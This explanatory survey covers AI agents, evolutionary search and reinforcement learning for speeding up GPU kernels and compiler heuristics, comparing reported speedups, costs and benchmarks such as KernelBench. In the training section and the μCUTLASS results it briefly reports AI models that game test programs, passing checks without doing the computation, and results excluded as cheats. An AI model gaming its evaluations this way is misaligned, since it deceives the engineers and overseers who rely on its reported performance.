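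Novikov and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to speed up a matrix-multiplication kernel used to train Gemini, but let it rewrite only the function that chooses tile sizes for each input shape. They collected real input shapes from the kernel's users, timed candidates on TPUs with half of the shapes, and saved the other half for a final test. A bad tile size slows this kernel but doesn't make its results wrong. The search therefore resembled autotuning, but it produced a general rule instead of one setting per shape. In another project, AlphaEvolve edited compiler-generated code for an attention kernel. Mistakes there could change the results, so the researchers checked every version on random inputs and had human experts confirm that the final one was correct.

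To see which parts of AlphaEvolve matter, the team ran ablations, experiments that remove one part at a time. They used two mathematical tasks rather than kernels. One was finding ways to multiply small matrices with fewer multiplications, and the other was fitting as many equal spheres as possible around a central one. Results on both tasks got worse when every prompt started from the original program instead of one from the database, and when prompts lacked background on the problem. Results on the matrix task also got worse when the team used only a small model, evolved only one function, or stopped the model from improving its own instructions. The team ran each setting with three random seeds and published the results only as curves.

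The ablations support the general design but don't measure how much each part contributes to a kernel search. Kernel timings are noisy, and the sphere problem has no obvious equivalent of a profiler, which can show why a kernel is slow.

*What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) examined 121 runs of four similar systems, with 100 search steps per run, on mathematical problems and programming contests. About 30% of the lines that the models added were exact copies of lines they had deleted earlier. The most common edit was to adjust a numerical setting, although changes to the program's structure were more likely to raise the score. In a typical run, only four to six successive edits led from the starting program to the best one, and most of the other steps led to dead ends.

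None of these tasks was a kernel either, but if kernel searches behave similarly, they use model calls for tuning that an autotuner could do more cheaply. Hari and colleagues suggest giving agents an autotuner as a tool, so that model calls can go towards changes that require understanding the code.

### A planner and many workers

A company usually has more than one slow kernel, so it also has to decide how to divide its search effort among them. *Speeding up GPU kernels by 38% with a multi-agent system*, by Lin, Modi and colleagues, describes a joint project of NVIDIA and Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. One planner agent assigned 235 kernel problems to worker agents and moved workers between problems as results came in. All the instructions were in one text file, which set out the output format, rules and tests. The workers learned to call the benchmark themselves and ran for three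 weeks without human help.

The workers found quite different improvements for different kernels. One kernel originally converted 32-bit numbers to a 4-bit format by scaling each number and then rounding it. A 4-bit format has only 16 possible values, so an agent replaced both operations with a comparison against precomputed thresholds.

Matrix multiplication was harder for the agents. The kernel they wrote from scratch ran at 86% of the speed of cuBLAS overall, although it was up to 9% faster than cuBLAS on some small inputs. The median score across all 235 problems was 0.56, on a scale where 0.5 is the optimised PyTorch baseline and 1 is the hardware limit. Lin and colleagues think that more GPUs would have helped, which is plausible because hundreds of agents had to share 27, but they didn't test this.

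### Supplying knowledge about the hardware

Adding agents helps less if none of them has information about how the chip works. This is a serious problem at Meta, which designs its own accelerator, MTIA. There is almost no public code for MTIA, so language models haven't learned to program it. The *KernelEvolve* system therefore combines its search with a knowledge base about the hardware Meta uses.

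KernelEvolve's search can branch from earlier kernels. A selection policy picks a kernel to work on, an operator turns it into a new one, a fitness function scores the result, and a termination rule ends the search. The same operator makes every kind of change, but its prompt varies. At each step, the system looks up information relevant to the latest test results and the target chip. Meta's team reports that KernelEvolve cuts development time from weeks to hours.

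General documentation may not be enough even for a well-known chip. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *KLINEAGE* that language models can name many optimisations but often fail to identify when to use them. For example, loading several numbers at once requires them to be suitably aligned in memory, and the kernel needs separate code for any left over at the end of a row. An agent that overlooks such a condition gets a compiler error, a wrong result or a slower kernel.

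KLINEAGE recovers these conditions by having an agent remove optimisations from expert kernels one at a time and test each simpler version. It then reverses the successful steps and writes each one up as a recipe that includes the conditions under which it works. A recipe enters the library only if another agent can use it to reproduce the gain. On the H100, 52 of 72 recipes passed.

Agents with these recipes produced correct kernels for all five test operations on two NVIDIA GPUs, averaging 1.12× the speed of the reference versions. The recipes came from expert kernels for the same operations, so this result mainly shows that the recipes preserve the experts' knowledge. In more informative tests on five other operations, agents with the recipes produced kernels that ran 1.73× as fast on the H100 as those from an agent that could read the experts' source code. The agent with the source code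 could copy individual optimisations but often missed how they had to work together.

### Training the model on measured speed

The systems described so far store what they learn in prompts, notes or databases and leave the language model unchanged. Reinforcement learning instead changes the model's weights. The model writes kernels, a test program compiles, checks and times them, and training makes the model more likely to write kernels like the fast, correct ones.

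Hari and colleagues point to three examples. Cognition AI trains its model Kevin over several turns, so it can learn to revise kernels as well as write them. CUDA-L1 uses contrastive reinforcement learning, which relies on comparing different versions of the code. CUDA Agent (2026) applies reinforcement learning on a larger scale to a model that works as an agent.

A trained model can apply what it learned in training to new kernels without a long prompt, so one training run can serve many searches. However, retraining a model for a new chip is harder than adding documents to a knowledge base. Training also can't reward a kernel the model never writes. Zhang and colleagues raise this problem for memories built from an agent's own attempts, which tend to stay close to patterns the model already uses. It should apply to reinforcement learning too.

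Errors in the test program are also more serious during training than during search. A search that finds a way to pass the test without doing the required computation produces one bad kernel, but a model rewarded for the same trick during training may learn to use it on every kernel.

### A simpler language and a known limit

An agent that writes a matrix kernel with NVIDIA's CUTLASS library has to produce a lot of complicated template code, and one mistake can waste an attempt. Hari and colleagues tried to get more out of each attempt by creating a small language, μCUTLASS, in which most kernels take 10 to 20 lines. The agent specifies choices such as the operation, number format, tile shape and fused operations. A compiler checks whether these choices are compatible and then generates the full code. The grammar is about 170 lines long, so it fits in the prompt.

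This restores part of the restricted search space of an autotuner. The agent gives up some tricks in exchange for fewer broken kernels.

The agents can also use the minimum time from the roofline model to decide what to try next. If g is the best kernel's time so far divided by this minimum, the system gives each proposed change the priority

priority = Sᵏ / (risk of failure × risk of no gain), with k = 1 + max(0, log₁₀(g/5))

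where S is the speedup that the model expects from the change. The two risks are scores that the model assigns.

Suppose one change has an expected speedup of 3× and a combined risk score of 4, while another has an expected speedup of 1.3× and a risk score of 1. If the kernel takes up to five times the minimum time, k is 1 and the priorities are 0.75 and 1.3, so the agent tries the lower-risk change first. If the kernel takes 50 times the minimum, k is 2 and the priorities are 2.25 and 1.69, so the agent tries the higher-risk change first.

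Hari and colleagues tested three OpenAI models on 59 KernelBench problems, with 40 attempts per problem on an H100. The table gives geometric mean speedups over PyTorch, counting only the kernels' GPU time and excluding results that the researchers judged to be cheats.

| Model | Ordinary kernel code | With μCUTLASS | With μCUTLASS and the hardware limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 0.40× | 1.27× | 1.56× |
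| GPT-5 | 0.86× | 1.69× | 2.07× |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.04× | 2.85× | 2.79× |

The μCUTLASS language helped every model, and the weakest one most. Adding information about the limit further improved the results of the two weaker models, but it did not help GPT-5.2 once that model had μCUTLASS. The researchers also removed parts of the guided search, such as ranking the ideas or summarising past attempts. With ordinary kernel code, removing any one part hurt GPT-5-mini's results but made little difference to GPT-5.2's, apparently because a strong model does much of this planning by itself.

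The exact size of these gains is uncertain. When the researchers repeated the GPT-5-mini test with a slightly different prompt, the speedup with both additions fell from 1.56× to 1.22×, although the order of the variants stayed the same.

The system can also use the hardware limit to decide when to stop searching. Hari and colleagues replayed the records of their searches with two stopping rules, which applied only once a kernel was faster than PyTorch. The search ended if the kernel came close enough to the limit, or if a certain number of attempts brought no improvement. The best settings saved 19 to 43% of the tokens and kept at least 95% of the average speedup.

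Those savings are probably a little optimistic, because the researchers chose the best of 48 settings for each variant on the same problems they used to measure the savings. Some of the savings also come from a rule that would work without any estimate of the limit. For GPT-5.2 with both additions, stopping within 25% of the limit saved 15% of the tokens, and adding a rule to stop after 16 attempts without progress raised this to 33%.

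### Where search stalls

Most of the gains come early. PyTorch's developers report that a large part of KernelAgent's improvement comes in the first round. In the μCUTLASS tests, GPT-5-mini with both additions found nearly all of its speedups above 2× within the first 10 of its 40 attempts. After that, an agent tends to make small changes to the same design.

A detailed guide can keep a single agent working for longer. Kundu and colleagues gave an agent eight hours to speed up the multiplication of two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices on an H100, and a playbook that listed techniques for this chip in the order to try them. The agent raised the speed from 4.6 to 766 trillion operations a second in 17 accepted steps. Moving from ordinary arithmetic to the Tensor Cores, along with better data loading and tiling, raised it from 19 to 541 trillion. Warp specialisation then raised it to 617 trillion, and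 changes to how the kernel waits for data and writes its results raised it to 720 trillion.

The final speed was 3.2% higher than cuBLAS's in the same test. But part of the last gain came from saving a transposed matrix between repeated calls, which helps only if the next call uses the same matrix. Kundu and colleagues therefore don't claim that the agent's basic multiplication routine is faster than NVIDIA's.

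A single agent did less well on a kernel that had to handle 16 different input sizes. This kernel multiplies the output of attention by a weight matrix and adds another matrix, the residual. On the scale where 0.5 is NVIDIA's optimised baseline, the agent stopped improving at 0.44, while a group of agents reached 0.55.

The agents in the group start with different strategies, such as fusion or lower precision. They share short notes on what worked or failed and why, and they can read one another's best kernels. After several failures in a row, an agent has to try a different algorithm, programming language or data layout. The agents could rewrite anything, but the winning solution for this kernel was close to autotuning. It still used cuBLAS for the matrix multiplication, with a table of settings for the different input sizes and a way to let cuBLAS add the residual itself.

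Kundu and colleagues then compared one agent with two cooperating agents on an attention kernel, using the language model Kimi K3. They ran each setup five times, with about 100 candidate kernels per run. The single agent averaged a speedup of 143× over a slow starting version (95% interval 108 to 191). Two agents averaged 183× with a small shared memory and 291× with unlimited shared memory (95% interval 197 to 434 for the latter). In pilot runs, four agents were not consistently better than two.

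Sharing seems to have helped here, but the evidence is weak. The p-value for the main difference is 0.047, and it rises to 0.09 without one irregular run. The setups also differed in several ways at once. Kundu and colleagues conclude that how much each form of coordination helps depends on the kernel and on whether the search is exploring, stuck or fine-tuning. Their runs fit this view, but a comparison of complete setups on one kernel can't show which form of coordination helps at which stage.

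### What a search costs

The published costs are hard to compare because each team measured something different:

| Search | Reported cost |
|---|---|
| Matrix multiplication by Kundu and colleagues | Eight hours; a few dollars to pass 700 trillion operations a second with Kimi K3, much more to reach 766 with Claude Opus 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues' *KLINEAGE* | $10 per kernel and GPU type, plus $131 once for the H100 recipes or $92 for those of a second GPU |
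| 235 kernels by Lin and colleagues | Three weeks on 27 NVIDIA B200 GPUs |
| AlphaEvolve by Novikov and colleagues | Thousands of model outputs per search; up to about 100 hours of computing to evaluate one candidate |

These figures leave out the work of the people who write the tests, build the system and check the final kernel. The last few percent of speed can be the most expensive. Kimi K3 stalled at about 718 trillion operations a second, and the only model that reached 766 also cost the most.

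If all 27 GPUs in the Cursor project were busy for three weeks, the search used about 58 GPU-hours per kernel. If such a search makes a kernel 1.38× as fast, and that kernel takes 1% of a workload's running time, the whole workload takes 0.28% less time by Amdahl's law. The search has then saved as much GPU time as it used after about 21,000 GPU-hours of that workload, not counting the fees for the language model. A company that runs the workload on 1,000 GPUs reaches that point in less than a day, while a research group with eight GPUs needs nearly four months.

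## What can automated search improve in compilers?

The agents in the previous section mostly rewrote a kernel's source code without changing the compiler. Search can also target the compiler, because the same source code can run at different speeds depending on how the compiler turns it into machine instructions.

### What a compiler decides

A compiler works in passes, each of which analyses or rewrites the program. LLVM, the open-source compiler framework that Triton uses, has more than 100 passes that rewrite code, according to *AutoPass* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2026). The order matters because each pass works on the code that the previous ones produced. For example, one pass unrolls a loop by copying its body several times, and another vectorises it, so that one instruction handles several numbers. Unrolling first gives the vectoriser different code to work on. Ten passes can run in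 3.6 million different orders, and many passes also have parameters, such as how many times to copy a loop's body.

Inlining replaces a call to a function with a copy of the function's body. This removes the overhead of the call and often lets the compiler simplify the copy, but it can also make the program too large for the processor's instruction cache. According to *MLGO* (Trofin, Lin and colleagues, 2021), LLVM decides whether to inline a call by estimating how much code would remain after simplification and comparing this estimate with a threshold, which depends on factors such as how often the program makes the call.

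Register allocation determines which values stay in registers and which go to slower memory. On a GPU, using more registers per thread can leave room for fewer threads, which was the problem with KernelAgent's matrix-vector kernel. Instruction scheduling affects register use too. If the compiler moves a memory load earlier, the data is more likely to arrive before it is needed, but it occupies a register for longer.

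Many of these problems are too hard to solve exactly. For example, finding the best set of inlining decisions for a whole program is NP-hard (Chen, Novikov and colleagues, 2026, *Magellan*), so in practice no known method can do it for large programs. Compilers therefore use heuristics, rules of thumb that work well on average.

Li and colleagues describe two programs that need different optimisations. Their QuickSort program passes lists of eight or fewer items to a short sorting routine. LLVM's standard settings inline this routine but give it low priority because it is small, even though it runs so often that unrolling its loops is worthwhile. The speed of BitCount, which counts the ones in binary numbers, depends more on keeping its busiest code in the instruction cache. A rule that always unrolled more loops might speed up QuickSort but slow down BitCount.

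### Tuning the compiler for one program

The most direct solution is to search for good settings for each program separately. In Li and colleagues' *AutoPass*, language-model agents read LLVM's reports on missed optimisations, propose a new sequence of passes, time the result and try again. Compared with -O3, LLVM's standard setting for fast code, the geometric mean speedup was 1.043× on an Intel processor and 1.117× on a Raspberry Pi 5, a small single-board computer. Two unusually favourable programs, QuickSort and BitCount, averaged 1.26×. AutoPass also beat a conventional autotuner when both were limited to three rounds, but conventional autotuners usually need many more.

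NVIDIA's CompileIQ, released in 2026, applies this idea to GPU kernels. It varies internal compiler settings that users normally can't change, such as how the compiler allocates registers and schedules instructions. The user writes a function that compiles the kernel with given settings, runs it and returns a score. CompileIQ starts with random combinations of settings and keeps the best ones. It then creates new combinations by changing individual settings (mutation) and by mixing settings from two good combinations (crossover), and repeats this for several generations.

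Such a search doesn't always find the best answer. NVIDIA demonstrates this by using CompileIQ to minimise x² + y, with only 117 possible combinations of x and y. After five generations, the best result was 3, although 2 was possible. NVIDIA says that 15 generations would almost always be enough here. Real compilers have far too many combinations to try all of them, so users can't tell how close their result is to the best possible.

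CompileIQ can also search for settings that balance running time, compile time and power use. It then returns a Pareto frontier, the set of candidates that can't improve on one measure without getting worse on another. Suppose that three versions of a kernel perform as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Version | Running time | Power |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 ms | 600 watts |
| B | 1.03 ms | 500 watts |
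| C | 1.05 ms | 550 watts |

Version C is not on the frontier because B is faster and uses less power. A and B are both on it because B takes 3% longer than A but uses 14% less energy per run. A data centre with a limited power supply might prefer B. A developer who recompiles often might accept a slightly slower kernel that compiles quickly.

The largest gain NVIDIA reports for CompileIQ is "up to 15%", which it says Meta achieved on kernels from the TritonBench benchmark collection and on kernels written in Helion, PyTorch's kernel language. This is a vendor's figure for isolated kernels. NVIDIA's *CompileIQ Documentation* reports gains of 2 to 3% "in some cases" for highly optimised workloads. The earlier worked example gained 1% after a search of nine and a half minutes.

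If kernels that take 90% of a workload's running time all become 1.03× as fast, the whole workload takes 2.6% less time. If the rest of the application stays the same, Amdahl's law limits the percentage saved overall to the percentage saved in those kernels. In that case, NVIDIA's claim that improvements of even fractions of a percent in such code have "outsized" effects on the application can't be literally true.

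NVIDIA warns that CompileIQ's settings can make the compiler hang, crash the kernel or silently produce wrong answers. There are too many combinations and dependencies to rule this out in advance, so users have to check the outputs on several inputs, just as they would for a kernel written by an AI agent. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey of language models in compilers, argues that choosing from a list of valid options guarantees a valid result, but NVIDIA's warning suggests that this does not hold for CompileIQ.

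### Writing a better general rule

A better heuristic inside the compiler helps without a separate search for each program. Google's researchers took this approach with MLGO, which replaced LLVM's rule for inlining to keep programs small with a neural network. They decided against tuning the old rule's parameters for each program because, in their experience, good values for one target often didn't suit another. Retuning would also have complicated every software release.

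They optimised for size first because, unlike running time, it is easy to measure without noise. For each inlining decision, the number of bytes saved is

caller before − caller after + callee, if the compiler can delete it

where the callee is the function being called. Suppose that the caller has 100 bytes and the callee 60, and that the caller has 150 bytes after inlining. If other code still needs the callee, the program grows by 50 bytes. If nothing else calls it, the compiler deletes the original and the program shrinks by 10.

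Trofin and colleagues used a neural network to decide whether LLVM should inline each function call. This reduced program size by up to 7% compared with LLVM's -Oz setting, which optimises for size. The network still worked well on the same programs after months of further changes to their code. LLVM's existing code carries out the inlining, so a bad decision can make a program larger but not incorrect.

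Magellan uses AlphaEvolve's search loop to write the rule as ordinary C++ code instead of training a network. The language model writes the logic but leaves numbers such as thresholds open, and an autotuner fills them in. This saves time because trying a new number doesn't require rebuilding the compiler. Using the autotuner also reduced the share of invalid attempts from more than 65% to 13%. With it, the search took about five hours to find a rule that made a Google search application more than 5% smaller. Without it, the search took a day and a half to reach a 5.23% reduction.

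The resulting rule has 143 lines, compared with 2,115 for LLVM's own. It is much more likely to inline functions that are called only once, which saves space when the compiler can then delete the original. Chen and colleagues caution that a rule that optimises for both size and speed might be longer.

The rule reduced the size of more than ten of Google's programs by an average of 8.79%, compared with 8.52% for a neural network that Google had trained about two years earlier. In May 2026, Novikov and colleagues reported that AlphaEvolve had reduced the "storage footprint of software" by nearly 9%, which is a measure of size and not speed. This is probably the same result, since they credit several of Magellan's developers.

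Improving speed was much harder. To test each inlining rule, Chen and colleagues used it to compile clang, LLVM's compiler for C and C++, and timed the resulting program. Starting from a rule that never inlined anything, Gemini 2.5 Pro got to within 2.4% of LLVM's rule and then stopped improving. Gemini 3 Pro started from the same point and ran for about a week without beating LLVM's rule. It beat LLVM's rule only when it started from Gemini 2.5 Pro's best rule, and the final version made clang 0.61% faster.

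The baseline was strong because it already used profile-guided optimisation, in which the compiler uses records from earlier runs to identify the busiest code. But the 0.61% gain is for one program and comes from a search that picked the best of many noisy timings. The gain on other programs could be smaller.

In register allocation, the search found a simple rule that gives every value the same priority. On a large search workload, it came within 0.15% of LLVM's more complicated rule.

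Two preliminary experiments applied Magellan to XLA, Google's compiler for machine learning. In one, a new rule for choosing between equivalent versions of a computation reduced the estimated cost by 7% compared with hand-designed rules. In the other, Magellan searched for ways to split a model's work among TPUs and did about as well as the top entries in a contest. Both experiments used cost estimates instead of running times on real chips, so it is unclear whether the new rules would make a model run faster.

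### Editing the intermediate code

AlphaEvolve has also changed XLA's output directly. Like Triton's compiler, XLA translates a program through several intermediate forms. Novikov and colleagues gave AlphaEvolve the intermediate code for a FlashAttention kernel and for the operations that prepare its inputs and process its outputs. The code came from one configuration of a transformer that runs on GPUs to serve users. Engineers normally read this code only for debugging, and the compiler had already optimised it heavily.

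AlphaEvolve sped up the kernel by 32% and the surrounding code by 15%. The final version passed the random-input tests and expert review mentioned earlier.

Novikov and colleagues gave no speedup for the whole model. If the kernel took 20% of the model's running time and the surrounding code took 5%, speedups of 1.32× and 1.15× respectively would reduce the total by 5.5%. Halving both shares would halve that saving. These shares are only examples, and the actual ones could be quite different.

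The experiment showed more room for improvement than CompileIQ's developers expect in highly optimised kernels. One likely reason is that AlphaEvolve could change the code itself, while CompileIQ can only choose between options the compiler already has. But AlphaEvolve's edits apply only to the code it was given. Novikov and colleagues suggest that compiler developers could add some of the optimisations to the compiler so that other programs could benefit too.

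### A small gain everywhere or a large gain in one place

Magellan's 0.61% speedup is much smaller than AlphaEvolve's 32%, but it comes from a general rule that can apply to every program the compiler handles. The table shows what share of a company's total computing time a tuned kernel would have to take up to save as much as a general 0.61% speedup.

| Speedup of the tuned kernel | Kernel's time saved | Share of total time needed |
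|---|---|---|
| 1.03× (CompileIQ, highly optimised workloads) | 2.9% | 21% |
| 1.15× (CompileIQ, best case) | 13% | 4.6% |
| 1.32× (AlphaEvolve, attention kernel) | 24% | 2.5% |

This assumes that the 0.61% holds for all of the company's programs, which nobody has shown. The figure was also measured on a CPU, and a better inlining rule for C++ might do little for GPU kernels.

General rules are most useful when running time is spread over a lot of code. Chen and colleagues point out that large production programs often have no single part that dominates. But in AI workloads, a few matrix-multiplication and attention kernels may take most of the chip time, so it is worth tuning each one separately. NVIDIA recommends CompileIQ for applications that spend 80% of their computing budget on 20% of the code. AlphaEvolve's tiling rule for Gemini falls between these approaches, because it covers many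 input shapes but only one kernel.

A company can use both approaches, but the combined gain may be smaller than the sum of the separate gains, because a better default rule can already make some of the improvements a tuner would find.

### What happens after a compiler update?

CompileIQ's lists of possible settings are specific to one compiler version, because a new version can change what a setting does or how it interacts with others. NVIDIA warns that tuned settings "rarely generalize" and may depend on the input shapes, GPU model, driver and compiler version. The same settings are certain to produce the same machine code only if the compiler is also the same.

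Some settings do work on kernels they weren't tuned for. NVIDIA's *Booster Packs* are collections of ready-made settings, including one for Helion kernels. According to NVIDIA's *Applying a Booster Pack to FlashInfer*, some of these settings also speed up certain cases of an attention kernel in FlashInfer on a B200 GPU. But NVIDIA doesn't guarantee a speedup, and it recommends a new search if the compiler, GPU or workload differs much from the original.

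SGLang, an open-source system for serving language models, has the same problem with tuned Triton kernels. Its developers wrote a change that lets it use settings from an older Triton version when the current one has none. SGLang then logs a warning that performance may suffer, although the default settings could be much slower than the older ones.

A team can keep the gain from tuning by staying with the old compiler, but then it misses any improvements in the new one. If it upgrades, it has to test the settings again and perhaps repeat the search. One search takes only nine and a half minutes, but covering every combination of 200 kernels, five input shapes and three GPU models would take about 20 days with one GPU of each model and searches run one at a time. AlphaEvolve's edits to intermediate code are probably at least as fragile as tuned settings, because a new XLA version may generate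 different code.

General rules seem to last longer. Chen and colleagues tested Magellan's size rule on four monthly snapshots of the same application as both the application and the compiler changed. The size reduction stayed between 5.75% and 5.95%. They didn't report a similar test for the speed rule.

Updates can also slow down kernels that nobody has tuned. PyTorch's *FBTriton Infra* describes how Meta maintains its own version of Triton. A risky change, such as a new LLVM version, can make training or serving less efficient without causing an error. Meta runs quick tests on every change and larger benchmarks, including distributed training jobs, at regular intervals. If one of these benchmarks slows down, engineers can trace the slowdown to a particular change. Tests on real production workloads can occupy GPU clusters for hours, so Meta runs those only on demand.

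## How much faster are AI-written kernels when timed alone?

Searching over compiler settings seldom speeds up a well-tuned kernel by more than a few percent. Reported speedups are larger for agents that rewrite the whole kernel, and many of those figures come from *KernelBench* (Ouyang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), a test for language models built from 250 pieces of PyTorch code.

### How KernelBench works

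Each problem consists of a PyTorch module and functions that generate its inputs in a fixed size and number format. The language model has to return a new module that computes the same result faster. It can choose which operations to replace and which language to write the replacements in, such as Triton or CUDA, NVIDIA's language for GPU code. Level 1 problems are single operations, Level 2 problems are short sequences of operations, and Level 3 problems are full architectures, such as AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and MiniGPT, a small language model.

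A test program compares the outputs of the two modules on five random inputs and then times both repeatedly. The score is

fastₚ = share of problems with a correct kernel that runs more than p times as fast as PyTorch

Suppose a model attempts four problems. Three of its kernels are correct, with speedups of 3×, 1.1× and 0.5×, and the fourth gives wrong results. Then fast₀ is 75%, fast₁ is 50% and fast₂ is 25%. Most papers quote fast₁, the share of problems where the kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch, so a kernel that is 1% faster counts as much as one that is ten times as fast.

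In the first tests, on an NVIDIA L40S GPU, each model had one attempt per problem. DeepSeek R1 did best, beating eager PyTorch on 49 of the 250 problems, or just under 20%. It did so on 12% of the problems at Level 1, 36% at Level 2 and 2% at Level 3. OpenAI's o1 beat PyTorch on 40 problems and GPT-4o on nine. More than 70% of the kernels from ordinary models and up to 55% of those from reasoning models failed to run or gave wrong results.

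R1 beat torch.compile on 38% of the Level 1 problems, three times as often as it beat eager PyTorch. On small operations, torch.compile can be the easier baseline because it adds a little overhead to every call, which can outweigh its gains.

When models could revise their kernels using error messages and profiler data, the best win rates rose from 12% to 43% at level 1, from 36% to 72% at level 2 and from 12% to 18% at level 3. Sampling the same model repeatedly did not always help. DeepSeek-V3 failed to write a correct kernel for any of a group of 34 convolution problems, even with 100 attempts at each.

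### From one attempt to hundreds

METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering*, which the AI-testing nonprofit published in February 2025, showed how much the first results had depended on effort. METR removed 45 KernelBench problems that it considered flawed and added 14 based on newer models, such as DeepSeek-V3. Its agent made up to 300 attempts per problem, using the better kernels as starting points for new attempts. (METR called this agent KernelAgent, but it has no connection with PyTorch's system of the same name.)

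On one H100, OpenAI's o3-mini achieved a geometric mean speedup of 1.81× over the plain PyTorch code. Taking the best kernel from any model for each problem raised this to 2.01×. In both cases, a problem without a faster kernel counted as 1×.

Most of the improvement came from the search rather than from newer models. In the original KernelBench tests, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 together reached a speedup of only 1.05×, again counting the best kernel for each problem. The same three models reached 1.81× with METR's agent.

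METR also calculated that, with o3-mini, the original code would have to run for an average of 27 hours on an H100 for such a search to pay for itself. At a speedup of 1.81×, those 27 hours become 15, so the search costs about as much as 12 hours of GPU time. But the 27 hours include only time spent running the code that the agent rewrites. If that code takes 10% of a workload's running time, the workload has to run for 270 hours before the search pays for itself.

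These savings apply to people who would otherwise run plain PyTorch. METR considered its baseline typical of small research groups but not of large AI developers, which it estimated put about five engineer-years into making each model architecture run efficiently. METR's agents also failed to adapt FlashAttention-2, the second version of the expert-written attention kernel, to new requirements.

### Beating PyTorch's compiler

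By 2026, agents were being measured against torch.compile. PyTorch tested its KernelAgent on the 100 Level 1 problems, using an H100. The geometric mean speedup over torch.compile was 1.56×, and 65 of the 100 kernels were faster than the compiler's. PyTorch left torch.compile at its default settings and switched off CUDA graphs, which reduce the time spent launching kernels by recording a series of launches and replaying it. With CUDA graphs on, the compiler might have done better on very short kernels.

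PyTorch also reports that the kernels reach 89% of the H100's hardware limit. This figure is the higher of two profiler readings, one for arithmetic unit use and one for memory bandwidth use. It shows how busy the chip is, which is not quite the same as how close the kernel is to its minimum time. For example, a kernel that reads all its data twice can keep the memory 89% busy and still take more than twice as long as necessary.

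*CUDA Agent* (Dai, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher win rates for a model trained with reinforcement learning. The abstract claims that the model beats torch.compile on 100%, 100% and 92% of the problems at the three levels, but the detailed results give 97%, 100% and 90%. These percentages are shares of problems, so 100% does not mean a doubling of speed. The table shows the speedups separately, as geometric means over correct kernels only, measured on NVIDIA H20 GPUs.

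| KernelBench level | Problems where CUDA Agent beats torch.compile | Speedup over torch.compile | Speedup over eager PyTorch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 97% | 1.87× | 2.48× |
| Level 2 | 100% | 2.80× | 3.27× |
| Level 3 | 90% | 1.52× | 1.80× |
| All | 96.8% | 2.11× | 2.60× |

The training reward may help explain the high win rates. A correct kernel earned the top reward if it took at least 5% less time than both eager PyTorch and torch.compile, and larger savings earned nothing extra. When the researchers rewarded the speedup itself, the trained model won on only 60% of the problems and its average speedup over torch.compile fell to 1.25×. They think rewarding raw speedups made the model concentrate on easy kernels.

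Models without this training did worse in the same agent loop. Claude Opus 4.5 beat torch.compile on 66% of the problems, with an average speedup of 1.46×, and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 1.42×. These are still large gains over the first KernelBench results, although the newer models had up to 200 turns per problem instead of one attempt.

*KernelOPT* (Poddar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes a more cautious system that gained much less. Its agents rewrote only the Triton kernels that torch.compile generates and left calls to NVIDIA's expert libraries unchanged. If no new kernel passed all the tests, the system kept the compiler's version. The geometric mean speedups over torch.compile were 1.40×, 1.15× and 1.07× at the three levels.

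KernelOPT seems to have improved 51, 31 and 12 of the problems at these levels. If the others count as 1×, the improved problems averaged about 1.9×, 1.6× and 1.3×. The low overall averages therefore come partly from the many problems where it found no improvement. KernelOPT's tests ran on a different GPU from CUDA Agent's and included a comparison with more precise 64-bit arithmetic, so the results can't show which agent is better.

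Both systems gained least on the complete architectures of Level 3, even though these have the most room for improvement in theory. *SOLAR* (2026), which describes a tool for calculating hardware limits, estimates that eager PyTorch takes 4.3 times the minimum time at Level 1, 21.6 times at Level 2 and 54.6 times at Level 3. But these minimums assume that fusion removes the unnecessary memory transfers, and that assumption becomes less realistic as programs get longer.

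### Competing with optimised code

*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark from NVIDIA, uses more demanding problems. Its 235 problems come from 124 AI models and include recent number formats and code for further training after a model's initial training. Besides speedups, it reports a score that is 0.5 at the baseline and 1 at the hardware limit. If t is the new kernel's time, b the baseline's time and m the calculated minimum, the score is

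(b − m) / ((b − m) + (t − m))

For example, if the baseline takes 3 milliseconds and the minimum is 1, a kernel that takes 2 milliseconds closes half the gap and scores about 0.67.

Cursor and NVIDIA used this benchmark for their 235 kernels. The 38% in the title of their post is the geometric mean speedup on B200 GPUs over PyTorch code that a single agent had already optimised. This baseline is harder to beat than plain PyTorch, but it isn't expert code. The agents' kernels beat it on 149 problems (63%) and were more than twice as fast on 45.

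Lin and colleagues' median score of 0.56 means their typical kernel closed only 21% of the gap between the baseline and the hardware limit. In the paper that introduced the benchmark, NVIDIA's own agent had a median score of 0.732, which means its typical kernel closed 63% of the gap. But the two teams probably used different baselines, so NVIDIA's result isn't necessarily better.

Some of the agents' kernels also run faster than code written by experts. For an attention operation from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B language model, Lin and colleagues report a kernel that runs 1.84× as fast as the version in the FlashInfer library.

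The public SOL-ExecBench leaderboard shows how much a kernel's measured speedup can depend on the baseline. On 20 August 2026, Kundu and colleagues ranked first on all five problems for which they had reported submissions. One was the backward pass of a mixture-of-experts layer, which sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks. Their kernel was 291× as fast as the PyTorch reference but only 1.13× as fast as NVIDIA's optimised baseline. The reference handles the layer's 256 subnetworks one after another, which leaves most of the GPU idle.

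Even an optimised baseline can be slow. On a problem about attention over stored text, the agents' kernel was about 62,000× as fast as the reference and 144× as fast as the optimised version. Five hand-picked problems also can't show how well the agents would do on the other 230.

Attention is a much harder test because experts have worked on it for years. In *AVO*, Chen, Ye and colleagues (2026) gave an agent seven days to improve an attention kernel for the B200. They compared the result with two expert kernels, FlashAttention-4 and one from cuDNN, NVIDIA's closed library of neural-network routines. For causal attention, in which each token can use only the tokens before it, the agent's kernel was 5.0 to 10.5% faster than FlashAttention-4 and 0.4 to 3.5% faster than cuDNN. Without this restriction, it was about 2% faster than cuDNN on long texts, and the differences on shorter ones were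 within measurement noise.

The agent had access to FlashAttention-4's source code, so it built on the experts' work. Its kernel was also tested on the same input sizes used in the search, while the expert kernels have to handle many others. But the improvements carried over to grouped-query attention, a variant that stores less data for each token. The agent adapted its kernel in another 30 minutes and beat cuDNN by up to 7.0% and FlashAttention-4 by up to 9.3%. A year earlier, METR's agents couldn't adapt FlashAttention-2.

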